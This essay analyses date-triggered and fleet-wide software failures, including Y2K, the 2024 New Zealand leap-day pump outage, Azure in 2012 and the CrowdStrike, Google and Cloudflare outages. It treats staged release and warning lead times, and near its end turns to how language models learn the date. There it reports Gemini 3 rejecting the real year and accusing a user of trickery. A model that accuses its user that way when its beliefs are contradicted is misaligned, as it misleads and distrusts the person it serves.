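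New Zealand's success did not show whether computers would work if their owners had not installed the repair. In Kazakhstan, systems controlling lifts and air conditioning in government buildings failed because nobody had installed the upgrades from Johnson Controls, an American manufacturer. Koskinen's favourite example was that lifts had turned out to be safe, but he also explained that a harmless machine could depend on a control system that used the date. In airport runway lights, for example, the chips did not need the date, but the system that switched the lights on and off did.

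New Zealand's rollover also could not show whether repairs that programmers had made for a single system, such as the one for the spy satellites, had worked. The telephone company Ameritech updated its software for Y2K and introduced so many errors into Milwaukee's government listings that it agreed to reprint them. In Manatee County, Florida, faulty Y2K repairs delayed correct utility bills for 20,000 customers by a month.

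Countries that had prepared less avoided the serious failures many people expected, but they had other reasons for doing so, so their success does not make New Zealand's calm better evidence in hindsight. McConnell said that most countries used computers in power and telephone systems mainly to provide information to managers, so a fault could reduce the quality of the service without cutting it off. Many late starters had also copied repairs from countries that began early. The coordinators who spoke on 4 January thought the outcome could have been very different if the date had come six months sooner. They also considered whether some of the late starters' problems had yet to appear.

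## Later failures set off by local time, universal time or a software release

On the morning of 29 February 2024, self-service petrol pumps across New Zealand would not take cards because the payment software could not handle the date. The extra day of a leap year had also caused NCR's cash machines and Comalco's smelters to fail in the 1990s. By 2024, a supplier could also break every copy of its software on any date by sending out a bad update over the internet. Less than five months after the pumps failed, the American security company CrowdStrike crashed its customers' computers with a single file. Google and Cloudflare made similar mistakes in 2025.

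### Petrol pumps on leap day

The software came from Invenco, which supplied about 1,200 sites, or 80 to 90% of New Zealand's petrol stations, according to RNZ's *Finding issue behind petrol station leap day glitch took some 'head scratching'* (2024). *February 29* (Gower, 2024) lists Allied Petroleum, Gull, Z, Waitomo and BP's truck stops among the brands affected. Drivers could still pay through some companies' apps or inside stations that had a shop, but unmanned stations had only the terminal at the pump.

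Invenco's staff were puzzled at first because the system had run for 15 years, including three earlier leap days, without this happening. John Scott of Invenco told RNZ that a recent upgrade had introduced the fault. He did not explain what was wrong with the new code.

Accounts of the outage's length range from about 10 hours to Scott's figure of 14. The pumps came back at about 7 p.m., so the shorter figure implies a start at around 9 a.m. and the longer one at around 5 a.m. If the terminals began refusing cards when the date changed at midnight, the outage lasted about 19 hours. The first failures could easily have gone unnoticed because few people buy petrol overnight.

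The fault apparently did not affect Invenco's payment systems in other countries, so they did not need an early warning from New Zealand. In a statement carried by NDTV's *Petrol Pumps In This Country Stopped Working Due To "Leap Year Glitch"* (2024), the company said that its systems elsewhere were unaffected, and Scott told The Canberra Times, in *Leap year glitch shuts some New Zealand fuel pumps*, that the fault was only in the New Zealand code. Code of Matt's *List of 2024 Leap Day Bugs* (2024) says that Invenco sent the correction to its terminals worldwide. That may be a misreading of Scott's remark about rolling it out "to the network", or Invenco may have sent it as a precaution. There seem to be no reports of its foreign terminals failing.

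If they had shared the fault, New Zealand's experience would have come too late for most of them. Invenco was still testing a fix at around midday New Zealand time, one hour before midnight in London. By the time the pumps were working again, it was an hour past midnight in New York and two hours before midnight in Los Angeles. Unlike Tandem, which had begun with a workaround in 1992, Invenco repaired the code and then had to install the new version.

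Other leap-day faults appeared further west. Code of Matt lists payment terminals at ICA, a Swedish grocery chain, and street lights in Paris that went off at midnight. These were different programs with the same sort of mistake. Midnight in Sweden was noon in New Zealand, three to seven hours after people there had noticed the failed pumps. A Swedish grocer who saw the news could have set a spare terminal's clock forward and tried a card. But as with the hospital failures of 1989, someone would have had to guess that an unrelated failure might apply to them.

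### A certificate for a day that did not exist

Microsoft's cloud service, then called Windows Azure, had its own leap-day fault in 2012. Customers rented virtual machines, which behave like separate computers although several can share one physical server. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012) explains how a small date error spread:

1. A new virtual machine starts on 29 February. A program inside it, the guest agent, tries to create a certificate, a file that lets the server send it passwords and keys in encrypted form. The certificate is meant to last one year.
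2. The agent works out the expiry date by adding one to the year. This gives 29 February 2013, which does not exist, so it can't create the certificate and it shuts down.
3. The server waits 25 minutes to hear from the agent and then restarts the virtual machine. After three failures, or 75 minutes, the control software treats the server's hardware as broken.
4. The control software moves that server's virtual machines to healthy servers. They start there as new machines, and the same thing happens again.

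The last step would have been right for a broken server, but because the fault was shared, it made working servers look broken too. To limit this, Microsoft had designed the control software to stop moving virtual machines and leave the problem to people when too many servers in a cluster of about 1,000 appeared faulty.

Every region became vulnerable at the same moment because the agents took the date from UTC. The first certificates failed at 00:00 UTC, four in the afternoon of 28 February on the American west coast. The local date in Hong Kong had changed to 29 February eight hours earlier without triggering any failures.

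The damage spread gradually, however. Virtual machines that were already running had valid certificates and kept working. Only new ones failed, and some clusters were starting many of them because Microsoft was installing new software there. While the fault spread more slowly through the other clusters, these reached their failure limit exactly 75 minutes after midnight UTC. Their alarms gave an unplanned early warning and brought in the developers, who identified the bug 2 hours 38 minutes after midnight. Seventeen minutes later, Microsoft stopped customers everywhere from creating or changing virtual machines, which it had never done before.

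Most applications that used several virtual machines were still running by then, some with reduced capacity. Microsoft said during the outage that it affected under 3.8% of hosted services, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows Azure Suffering Major Outage* (2012). So a fault tied to UTC can still reach some copies before others if it also needs a second condition, in this case a fresh start.

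Local dates would have given Microsoft more time. A data centre in Hong Kong would have failed 8 hours before one in London and 13 hours before one in New York. Microsoft was ready to send the repaired agent to all clusters after 10 hours 11 minutes, which would have been too late for London and barely in time for New York. But the order to stop creating virtual machines came in less than three hours, so it could have reached both in time.

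The same error is still easy to make. Code of Matt notes that in 2024 Phoenix, a toolkit for building websites, tried to create certificates that expired on 29 February 2025, a date that does not exist.

Microsoft then caused a second outage by rushing to finish the repair. For most clusters, it had tested the new agent in a test cluster, on some of its own applications and on one production cluster before sending it to the rest. Seven clusters were only partly updated and needed an older version of the software that runs on each server. Such a change normally takes many hours, because the system updates only some of a customer's virtual machines at a time. Microsoft tried it on one server and then sent it to every server in the seven clusters at once, in what it called a "blast" update.

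The package contained a networking component that did not work with the older software. Staff had tested whether virtual machines started, but not whether they could reach the network. Every virtual machine in the seven clusters lost its network connection at once, including those the leap-day bug had not affected. The clusters were largely working again after just over five hours, but staff spent the rest of the day restoring individual servers by hand.

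### Seventy-eight minutes in July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the company sent a new file of attack patterns to its Windows sensors at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Computers that received the file crashed. The Hacker News (2024) put the number at millions of Windows devices, while CrowdStrike reported the damage only as a share of its sensors.

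CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the defect, by then almost five months old, to sensor version 7.11, released on 28 February. This version introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nothing went wrong at first because the test patterns and the first four that CrowdStrike released had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value.

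On 19 July one new pattern required a specific value in field 21. The sensor's list of values ended before that field, so the sensor read past the end of the list into memory it could not use. Because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. A separate program was supposed to reject bad patterns before release, but it was also written as if the sensor would supply 21 values.

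Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet connected, but it did little for those that already had the file, because the sensor stores these files on the computer's own disk. CrowdStrike's driver also loads early when Windows starts, to catch malicious software that tries to start first. A crashed computer would therefore tend to load the bad file again when it restarted and crash before it could fetch a good one, and somebody would have to repair it individually.

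Recovery took far longer than withdrawing the release. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that just over 97% of Windows sensors were back online on the afternoon of 24 July, California time, nearly six days after the release, and about 99% on 29 July. The number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

Time zones probably affected who was hit, though no clock triggered the fault. The release came just after 2 p.m. in Sydney and just after midnight in New York. An office computer that was on in Sydney could receive the file, while one switched off for the night in New York would have missed it. A map of crashed desktop computers might therefore have suggested that the failure had spread west from Australia, and would have been as misleading as a map of the GPS failures in August 1999.

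### How staged release works

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor gradually, first to its own staff, then to customers who had volunteered to get them early, and then to everyone else, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Version 7.11 had gone through this process without crashing any computers, because no pattern file yet used field 21. Pattern files did not go through this process but went to every sensor that was online, so customers who had kept an older version were safe only if it was older than 7.11.

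In a staged release, the operator sends an update to a small part of a fleet first and to the rest only if no fault appears. This resembles midnight moving across the time zones, except that the operator chooses the order and can stop the release. Neumann's comparison to a king's taster therefore fits staged release better than it fitted New Zealand.

The people who receive a new release first should be able to tolerate a failure, and their computers should resemble everyone else's, but these aims can conflict. According to *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, releases its programs first to its own employees' traffic and then to growing percentages of customers, beginning with those who don't pay. Employees can report trouble quickly, but they may not use the features that large customers depend on.

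In a staged release, the pause between stages is the lead time for the machines that come next. Suppose an operator sends a file to 1% of its fleet, then to 10%, then to all of it, and takes 78 minutes, as CrowdStrike did, to notice a problem and withdraw the file. With two-hour pauses, 99% of the fleet never receives the file. With half-hour pauses, the last stage begins after 60 minutes, 18 minutes before the withdrawal, and the fault reaches the whole fleet. The response could take longer in practice, because failures on 1% of machines may attract less attention than failures on all of them.

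The operator also has less to do in that time than Tandem or NCR did. It can protect the later stages just by stopping the update, without understanding the fault or repairing it. Cloudflare's system can do this automatically. Each team decides beforehand how long to wait, which measurements show that a release has failed and what happens next. If a step fails, the system starts restoring the old version and can alert the team.

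An operator that only counts errors might miss a crash, because a crashed computer can't send an error report. The operator also has to notice when machines stop reporting, as FEMA's regional offices did when they contacted states that had sent no Y2K report. A virtual machine can also look healthy when nobody can reach it, as Microsoft found with its seven clusters.

### How data and settings escaped the stages

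Google also treated program code and data differently, with much the same result on 12 June 2025. Its incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), concerns Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is allowed and within the customer's limits. On 29 May Google began adding a new check to Service Control, releasing the code region by region. The release caused no failures because the new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, which nobody had yet made.

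At about 10:45 a.m. in California on 12 June, someone entered a policy with blank fields. The system copied it to every region within seconds, because customers' limits apply worldwide. The copy of Service Control in each region then ran the new code, found a blank where it expected a value and crashed. Each copy restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. An off switch for the new check was ready to go out after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere after 40. In one large American region, so many copies of the software restarted together that they overloaded the database they needed, and recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

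Customers took longer to learn what was happening. Google's public status page depended on the services that had failed, so its first notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google's cloud and lost that too. Ventrata, which handles online orders and payments, first reported trouble 42 minutes after the bad policy went in and named Google as the cause 18 minutes later. By then the off switch had been in place for about 20 minutes. Derbyshire's emailed warning had the same problem in 1992.

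Cloudflare had two such failures within three weeks later that year. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes a file that Cloudflare generated every five minutes and sent to all its machines. The file listed the features that a machine-learning model used to tell automated visitors from people. It normally listed about 60, and the software that read it allowed 200. A change to database permissions caused duplicate entries, which took the file over the limit. The newer version of Cloudflare's software then failed and returned error pages.

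The database change was going out gradually. Whether a new file was good or bad depended on which part of the database produced it, so the whole network failed, recovered and failed again. This looked like an attack, especially since Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also happened to go down. The gradual rollout made the cause harder to find and gave no protection, because every new file went to the whole network.

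On 5 December Cloudflare used its gradual and instant systems within the same piece of work (Cloudflare, 2025). To protect customers from a newly announced vulnerability, it was gradually releasing a change that increased the amount of each web request it could inspect. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so engineers turned it off through the settings system, which reached the whole network in about a minute. The new setting triggered an error that had been in the older version of the software for years. The error could affect customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served, but not those on the newer version, which was written in a different programming language.

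| Incident | Time to reach the fleet | Time until the operator stopped or withdrew it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | As each computer connected | 78 minutes | Just over 97% of sensors after nearly six days |
| Google, 12 June 2025 | Seconds | 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes in the slowest region |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Seconds | 2 hours 56 minutes | Most traffic after 3 hours 2 minutes |
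| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | About 1 minute | 24 minutes | 25 minutes |

The November times start from the first errors on customer traffic in Prince's timeline. Cloudflare's later *Code Orange* gives a shorter outage of about two hours and ten minutes, without explaining the difference.

Even Cloudflare's fastest response took more than 20 times as long as the change took to spread. In December, automatic alarms led the company to declare an incident at 08:50, two minutes after the setting had reached every server. An hour's pause after a small first stage would probably have confined both that fault and Google's to the first stage. In November, an hour would not have been long enough if finding the cause had still taken three hours. But with a staged release, engineers would have seen errors only on the machines with the new file, a strong clue to the cause.

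The companies had reasons for sending data and settings so quickly. Attackers change their methods, and while a security company tests a new pattern on 1% of its fleet, the other 99% lacks it. Google's limits have to be consistent between regions. The Pragmatic Engineer, in *The Pulse*, adds that releasing settings gradually takes a lot of work, slows development and brings benefits that nobody sees when it succeeds, so it may not be worthwhile for smaller companies.

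For very large fleets, the argument for speed is weaker than it looks. Cloudflare itself concluded that near-instant changes are rarely necessary. The settings change that broke its network in December turned off a tool nobody needed then, and CrowdStrike's file was meant to gather information about possible new techniques. Either update could probably have waited a few hours. Staff may also have thought these files were less dangerous than programs. CrowdStrike stressed, correctly, that its file was configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver", but the file decided which part of the code would run.

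All three companies promised to extend staged release to this material. CrowdStrike now tests every new pattern and sends it to successive groups, called rings, pausing after each one to collect measurements. It can withdraw a pattern between rings, and customers can choose where and when they receive new files. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) described the extra stages as complete by 6 August, less than three weeks after the crash. Google said it would copy data between regions gradually, with enough time to detect problems.

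Cloudflare had begun similar work after its November failure but had not finished it when the December failure happened. On 1 May, it announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that the project was complete, including Snapstone, a tool for changing settings more safely. Anyone who can update a whole fleet at once, including the developer of an AI model, can also choose whether to do so.

More stages would not have caught every fault in this group. A small first stage can miss a rare failure by chance, and even a large one can't reveal a fault whose trigger has not yet occurred. Google's code reached every region before the policy that would crash it existed. Invenco could have installed its upgrade at one petrol station, watched it for months and found nothing wrong until 29 February, when all the others would have failed too. To catch that fault, Invenco would have needed to set the first station's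 clock forward, as the FAA had done with its test machine in the 1990s.

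## When an early failure leaves enough time to act

Whether a response is fast enough depends on the lead time, which differs from one copy of the software to the next. Tandem took at least about four hours to respond in 1992 and still protected its customers in Europe and America. Cloudflare responded in 24 minutes in December 2025, which was too late for all of its servers.

### The lead-time condition

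A warning can prevent a failure at a particular copy only if

time to notice + report + diagnose + find a remedy + send it + apply it < lead time of that copy

One diagnosis and one remedy can serve a whole fleet, so the time needed to diagnose the fault and develop a remedy is mostly the same for every site. The time to apply the remedy varies more, since one site may have an operator at the keyboard while another waits for a technician to drive there.

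Any one of these steps can use up the lead time. For the NCR cash machines, the slow step was noticing the fault. For the UUPC mail program it was sending the warning, and at Tiwai Point it was finding and installing a repair.

A warning has some value even before a fix exists. A manager who hears that the same model of computer is failing further east can call in staff and prepare paper forms, which may shorten an outage that nobody can prevent.

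For the warning to be useful, the sentinel must also have the same fault as the later copies. No computer in New Zealand had the fault that affected the spy satellites. The sentinel's failure must be visible from outside, not hidden by a green status rating. People further west must believe the report, which is harder on a night full of rumours. They must also have a remedy whose consequences they can accept, which for a smelter rules out switching off the current.

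### The cases compared

The table compares the main cases. The lower figure for the petrol pumps comes from ERPEC News Live's *Pumps on self-serve sites in NZ break on leap day*, which quotes the New Zealand Herald.

| Case | Lead time | Response time | Remedy | Share of the fleet spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Terminal System, 1989 | 5 hours to the American east coast | Apparently longer than the lead time | None in time | Apparently none |
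| Tandem clocks, 1992 | 2 hours (Sydney) to 18 (New York) | 4 to 9 hours | Moving the clock, or a planned restart | Users in Europe and America |
| NCR cash machines, 1992–93 | 2 hours (Sydney) to 18 (New York) | Perhaps 10 to 12 hours | A fix from the supplier | Some machines further west |
| Comalco smelters, 1996 | 2 hours | At least 12 hours | Repairing the program | None, since the only other known plant failed |
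| Airport wind alerts, 2000 | None, because they used GMT | 5 minutes to over 2 hours | Restarting | None of the eight affected airports |
| Windows Azure, 2012 | None by the clock, longer for machines that did not restart | Just under 3 hours | Stopping customers from creating or changing virtual machines | Over 96% of hosted services |
| Petrol pumps, 2024 | None within New Zealand | 10 to 14 hours | Corrected code | None of the terminals with the fault, as far as anyone has reported |
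| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None for computers that were online | 78 minutes | Withdrawing the file | Computers that connected later |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | About a minute at most | 24 minutes | Reversing the setting | None of the customers exposed to the fault |

Few of these fleets have published sizes for each region, so the last column mostly describes which copies escaped. Some, such as office computers switched off for the night and virtual machines already running, escaped for reasons unrelated to time zones. Ordinary differences in use gave them unplanned lead time.

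Tandem's response took the same time for every customer, but Sydney had only two hours before the failure reached it, while London had 13. Even ETSL, working on the spot, needed three and a half hours. To protect Sydney, someone would have had to find the workaround and phone it across the Tasman Sea within two hours.

### Why moving a clock can work when a repair is too slow

Programmers repairing a defect have to understand it, change the code, test the change and install it. An operator can move the clock instead, and only has to know that the date or time is the trigger, which is often fairly obvious from the hour of the failure.

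Setting a clock back also increases the lead time. If a fault depends on a computer's own clock, setting that clock back 24 hours delays the fault by 24 hours. A bank in Sydney that did this at 2:30 p.m. on the day of the Tandem fault would have had 24 and a half hours left instead of half an hour. By any estimate of Tandem's response time, that would have been long enough to wait for its answer. A two-year change like ETSL's would have allowed time for almost any repair.

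However, changing a clock can itself cause failures. Neumann reports that some systems passed Year 2000 tests with their clocks set forward, then failed when staff restored the correct date, because the programs could not handle a clock moving backwards. In 1993, a forward jump caused an accident at a German steel producer whose computers took the time from a radio signal. When summer time began, the clock jumped an hour, so ingots that needed another hour to cool appeared to be ready. They were still molten, and the splashing steel damaged part of the plant.

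Changing a computer's clock also doesn't help with dates that come from outside. If a shop's terminal rejects cards because it cannot read the expiry year 00, it will still reject them after its clock is changed, because the year is on the card. A computer with a changed clock may also stamp the records it sends with a date that other computers reject, a risk that ETSL took in 1992.

### An invented fleet in four regions

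Suppose a company has 1,000 identical payment computers with a fault that triggers at local midnight on 31 December. The response time includes every step needed to put the remedy in place, and a computer avoids the failure if this is done before midnight in its time zone.

| Region | Copies | Lead time | Saved if the response takes 4 hours | Saved if it takes 14 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 50 | 0 hours | 0 | 0 |
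| Eastern Australia | 150 | 2 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Britain | 300 | 13 hours | 300 | 0 |
| Eastern United States | 500 | 18 hours | 500 | 500 |
| Whole fleet | 1,000 | | 800 (80%) | 500 (50%) |

The share of computers saved falls in steps as response time increases. If the company cuts its response time from 14 hours to 12, it saves another 300 computers. Cutting it further to 4 hours saves no more, although the computers that have already failed come back sooner. The company must respond in under two hours to save any in Australia.

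The result also depends on where the copies are. If Australia had 500 computers and the United States had 150, with the other regions unchanged, a four-hour response would save 45% of the fleet and a 14-hour response would save 15%.

So far we have assumed that each region applies the remedy to all its copies at once. This is realistic when a supplier can send one command over a network, but less so when somebody has to visit each machine. Suppose the instructions are ready after 10 hours and the staff in each region can reset 60 computers an hour. Britain has three hours left and saves 180. The eastern United States has eight hours and saves 480. The total is 660, or 66% of the fleet, although the instructions reached 80% in time. Hiring enough extra people to double the staff for the night would save all 800 computers in these two regions, 140 more than before, while finding the remedy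 an hour sooner would save at most 80 more.

### How much the absence of an alarm proves

On the night of the Year 2000 rollover, people further west had to interpret an absence of failures. How much this should have reassured them depends on how likely the sentinel would have been to raise an alarm if the fault had existed. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence.

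In a hypothetical group of 1,000 fleets, 100 have a serious date fault. An owner who knows nothing else should put the chance of a fault at 10%. We assume for now that there are no false alarms, so the 900 sound fleets produce no alarms.

- If the sentinel raises an alarm in 10% of faulty fleets, 10 owners hear one. The other 90 hear nothing, as do the 900 with sound fleets. An owner who hears nothing has a 90 in 990 chance of having the fault, or about 9%.
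- If the sentinel raises an alarm in 73% of faulty fleets, only 27 faulty fleets stay quiet. The chance is then 27 in 927, or about 3%.

For any probability d that the sentinel would have raised an alarm, the general formula is

chance of a fault after no alarm = 0.1 × (1 − d) ÷ [0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9]

In this example, an owner with a poor sentinel has learned almost nothing.

Both values of d are plausible, because an alarm needs several things to go right. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the sentinel shares the fault, a 90% chance that it then fails visibly, and a 90% chance that the report then arrives in time and somebody believes it. Then d is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. With chances of 50%, 40% and 50%, d drops to 0.1, which makes the sentinel close to useless even though each step works about half the time.

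The value of d also depends on the kind of fault and the hour. By midnight in London, d might have been high for a fault that would have stopped turbines in New Zealand but close to zero for one in monthly billing. After a night with no reported failures, an owner in London should therefore have revised the probabilities of these two faults by quite different amounts.

### Why more identical sentinels add little

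An owner with a poor sentinel might want to watch additional sentinels, which works well if they differ from one another. If each of ten sentinels has an independent 10% chance of raising an alarm about a real fault, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If none of the ten raises an alarm, the probability of a fault falls from the 10% prior to under 4%.

Ten identical sentinels help less. In the example with chances of 50%, 40% and 50%, the first 50% is the chance that the sentinel has the same fault as the later copies. If one sentinel lacks the fault, so do the other nine, and none of them can reveal it. More copies only make it more likely that at least one fails visibly and that a report gets through. If no report comes from any of the ten, the chance that the later copies have the fault is still about 5.8%, and adding more sentinels can't bring it below 5.3%. If the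 fault produces a wrong total without stopping the machine, it will probably go unnoticed on every copy for the same reason, so the extra copies help even less.

Nuclear engineers have a similar difficulty with backups. They call it a common-cause failure when several parts fail for one shared reason, and the NRC calls preventing such failures "very important to plant safety". In a boiling water reactor, the protection system that shuts the reactor down in an emergency has many redundant parts. According to *Multi-Group Staggered Tests for Highly Redundant Systems*, an earlier American study of one design found that shared failures accounted for most of that system's unreliability. With so many spare parts, separate breakdowns hardly ever make the whole system fail.

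*Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish 2026) gives an example in which an emergency diesel generator fails to start about 2.2 times in 1,000. If two generators failed independently, both would fail about 5 times in a million. Degonish's estimates for a shared failure of the pair range from about 13 to 32 in a million, depending on how the analyst assumes plants carried out their tests. So a shared cause is several times as likely as a coincidence to disable both. These estimates are uncertain because the data contain only one shared failure to start, against about 145 independent ones.

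### What 300 clean trials cover

Testers often express confidence in a program as the number of trials it has completed without a failure. If a program failed at random in 1% of runs, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 clean runs are fairly good evidence that the program fails in less than 1% of runs, if the runs were independent and later use resembles them.

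A date fault breaks both conditions. Suppose a program fails on every 29 February and on no other day. If a tester runs it on 300 days picked at random from a four-year cycle of 1,461 days, the chance of including the leap day is about 19%. The tester will probably see 300 clean runs and conclude that the failure rate is low. That is true averaged over four years, but every copy will fail on 29 February. A single run with the clock set to that date would have found the fault.

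Running 300 copies on one ordinary day is no better, because they all process the same date. CrowdStrike's sensor had worked with every earlier pattern file for almost five months, on very many computers, but none of those files had made it look up the missing value. Running the same files on more computers would not have revealed the fault, but one test file with a specific value in field 21 probably would have.

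NRC (2024) guidance on digital control systems gives a similar warning. A hidden design defect can get through development, checking and testing, and particular events or plant conditions can then trigger it in several redundant parts at once. The number of clean tests therefore means little without a list of the conditions they covered.

Setting a clock forward extends that list, but not to everything. Neumann pointed out in 1998 that a system that passed a test with its clock set forward might still fail to work with other systems when the date arrived.

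### Testing standby parts in turn

Nuclear plants also use an arrangement similar to a sequence of time zones. A standby generator can break while idle, and nobody finds out until somebody tries to start it. Suppose a plant has four generators and tests each one every 28 days.

If staff test all four generators on the same day every 28 days, a fault that disables all of them can stay hidden for nearly 28 days, or 14 on average if it appears at a random time. If staff instead test one generator each week, they run the same number of tests, but such a fault stays hidden for at most 7 days and for 3.5 on average. In general, if staff test each of m parts once every interval T, a fault that disables all the parts can stay hidden for up to T when they test the parts together, but only up to T/m when they test them in turn at even intervals. Engineers call the second schedule staggered testing.

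*Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum* (Krcal and Bäckström, 2014) expresses the gain as a probability. At a random moment, a shared failure of k parts is up to k times less likely to be present under staggered testing, because each of the k tests can reveal it. The gain is smaller when the tests are unevenly spaced. If a fault affects only two of the four generators, and their tests are a week apart, the gaps between tests alternate between 7 and 21 days. The fault then stays hidden for 8.75 days on average, instead of 7 with even spacing.

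The method relies on what people do after a test. *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, by Stott, Britton and colleagues, uses an example with three parts, A, B and C. If A passes, it has not failed, either alone or as part of a shared failure, but B and C could still have failed together. If A fails, B and C may have failed too, so staff test them straight away. Otherwise, B and C would wait for their scheduled tests, and the plant would lose much of the benefit of finding the fault early.

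When staff at an American plant find one diesel generator inoperable, Degonish writes, the plant's operating rules require them to take follow-up action on the other within 24 hours. A more basic reason for testing the generators in turn is that it keeps backup power available during the test.

Krcal and Bäckström warn against inferring too much from one passed test. Their software treats testing as perfect, so once a part passes, it sets the probability of any shared failure that includes that part to zero. They discuss a more cautious method, which keeps the part's total probability of failure unchanged but assigns more of it to failures of smaller groups. Caution seems right for software, because a test without the trigger gives very little evidence about a fault that needs it.

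Staggering also becomes impractical when there are too many parts to test one at a time. *Multi-Group Staggered Tests* proposes staggering groups of parts instead, much as a software company releases an update to one group of customers after another.

Shorter gaps are better for generator tests, which only find failures that are already there, but a software release can cause a failure, so the gaps between releases have to be longer than the response time.

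### False alarms

A closely watched sentinel will sometimes raise a false alarm. Suppose it does so for 5% of sound fleets, or 45 of the 900 sound fleets among the 1,000 above. The good sentinel also raises an alarm for 73 faulty fleets, so 73 of its 118 alarms, or 62%, are real. For the poor sentinel, only 10 of 55 alarms, or 18%, are real, and the absence of an alarm is little evidence that a fleet is sound.

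Whether to act on an 18% chance depends on how much disruption the action causes. If moving a clock disrupts service for one hour and a failure would stop it for 20 hours, moving the clock is worthwhile whenever the chance of a failure is above 1 in 20, assuming that the move works. An owner should then act even on the poor sentinel's alarm. If the only remedy is a ten-hour shutdown, the chance has to be above one half, so only the good sentinel's alarm would justify it.

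The action can also do damage that a count of hours leaves out, such as the risk to patients if a hospital switches off a working drug dispenser. It can also spread the outage, as Microsoft's rushed repair did in 2012. Frequent false alarms make people slower to believe the next alarm, which lowers d for real faults.

Owners can guard against false alarms by waiting for a second report. If false alarms at two sentinels are independent, both sentinels will raise a false alarm for only about 2 of the 900 sound fleets. If real alarms are independent too, about 53 of the 100 faulty fleets will be reported by both good sentinels, and about 96% of double alarms will be correct. But owners who wait for both will miss 20 faulty fleets that one good sentinel would have reported. Two news stories that repeat the same rumour are not independent reports, even if they come from different countries.

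### Deciding in advance which report triggers which action

People use up lead time when they have to work out what a report means, who may authorise a response and whether the response is justified. They can settle much of this beforehand. Under the 24-hour rule for diesel generators, for example, staff don't have to debate whether one failure is a coincidence before they check the other generator.

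The issue of the RISKS Digest that carried the Tandem story also included a more informal example. Fred Baube recalled campaigning as a schoolboy for a candidate near Buffalo, New York, who wanted a supporter at every voting machine when the polls opened, to vote and to test the machine. Anyone who found a problem was to demand that officials close the machine, and then telephone the county Board of Elections. Every machine in the town turned out to accept only votes for a single party's whole list. Because the supporters already knew what to do, hurried calls got the machines closed, and the machines were working properly later that morning. The supporters did not need to know why the machines were wrong, or whether someone had done it on purpose.

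People can take some precautions without waiting for a failure. Neumann's collection includes a Space Shuttle launch delayed because it was due to cross the end of 1989, when the clocks would enter a new year and add a leap second at the same moment. The delay avoided the risk to its software. Postponement takes time but doesn't require anyone to diagnose a fault.

For the company with 1,000 payment computers, a sensible set of rules might be:

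| Report | Action |
|---|---|
| One computer in New Zealand stops at midnight | Call in staff, and list every site with the same model and software |
| Several stop at midnight, or a site in another time zone does | Set back the clocks at sites that have not reached midnight |
| The supplier confirms the cause | Test the repair on one computer, then install it region by region |

The less disruptive action comes first, when the evidence is weakest. The company would need to rehearse the second action, the clock change, before the night, because a change that breaks the records could do more harm than the fault. It should also decide how long it can wait for confirmation. If only one New Zealand computer has stopped, a report from Sydney takes at least another two hours, and by then Sydney's computers will already have failed. If the response takes four hours, waiting extends the total to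 six, and the company still saves 80% of its computers. If the response takes 12 hours, waiting extends the total to 14, so Britain's computers fail too and the share saved drops to 50%.

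## AI behaviour triggered by a date or an event

The owner of those payment computers could work out in advance when each would reach midnight, because each had a clock. A language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, has no clock. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a running model normally receives only text, with no direct access to elapsed time. A date can therefore trigger a fault in a model only if the text it receives contains the date or some hint of it.

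### How a model learns the date

The software around an AI model usually supplies the date, often in the system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before a user's first message. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, examined six models from five developers. In all six, the software that prepares each request writes a date into the instructions, and in five it takes that date from its computer's clock. The exception, Llama 3.1, is given 26 July 2024 unless somebody supplies another date, so a copy can keep receiving a date that is years old.

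Companies that offer models over the internet can also add the date. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) asked the model Qwen3 for the date through the online service OpenRouter, with an empty system prompt, no tools and no internet access. It correctly answered 10 July 2026. Qwen3's standard software does not supply a date, so the service must have added it.

The computer that supplies the date may be far from the user. If a server in Virginia runs on UTC, a user in Auckland in January gets yesterday's date until one in the afternoon. The server's clock would trigger a fault tied to that date, wherever the users were.

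A model with access to the internet or a calendar can look up the date. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that the researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release in November 2025, when the model had no such access. Its training data ended in 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model rejected the year 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery, then gave the right date once it could access live information.

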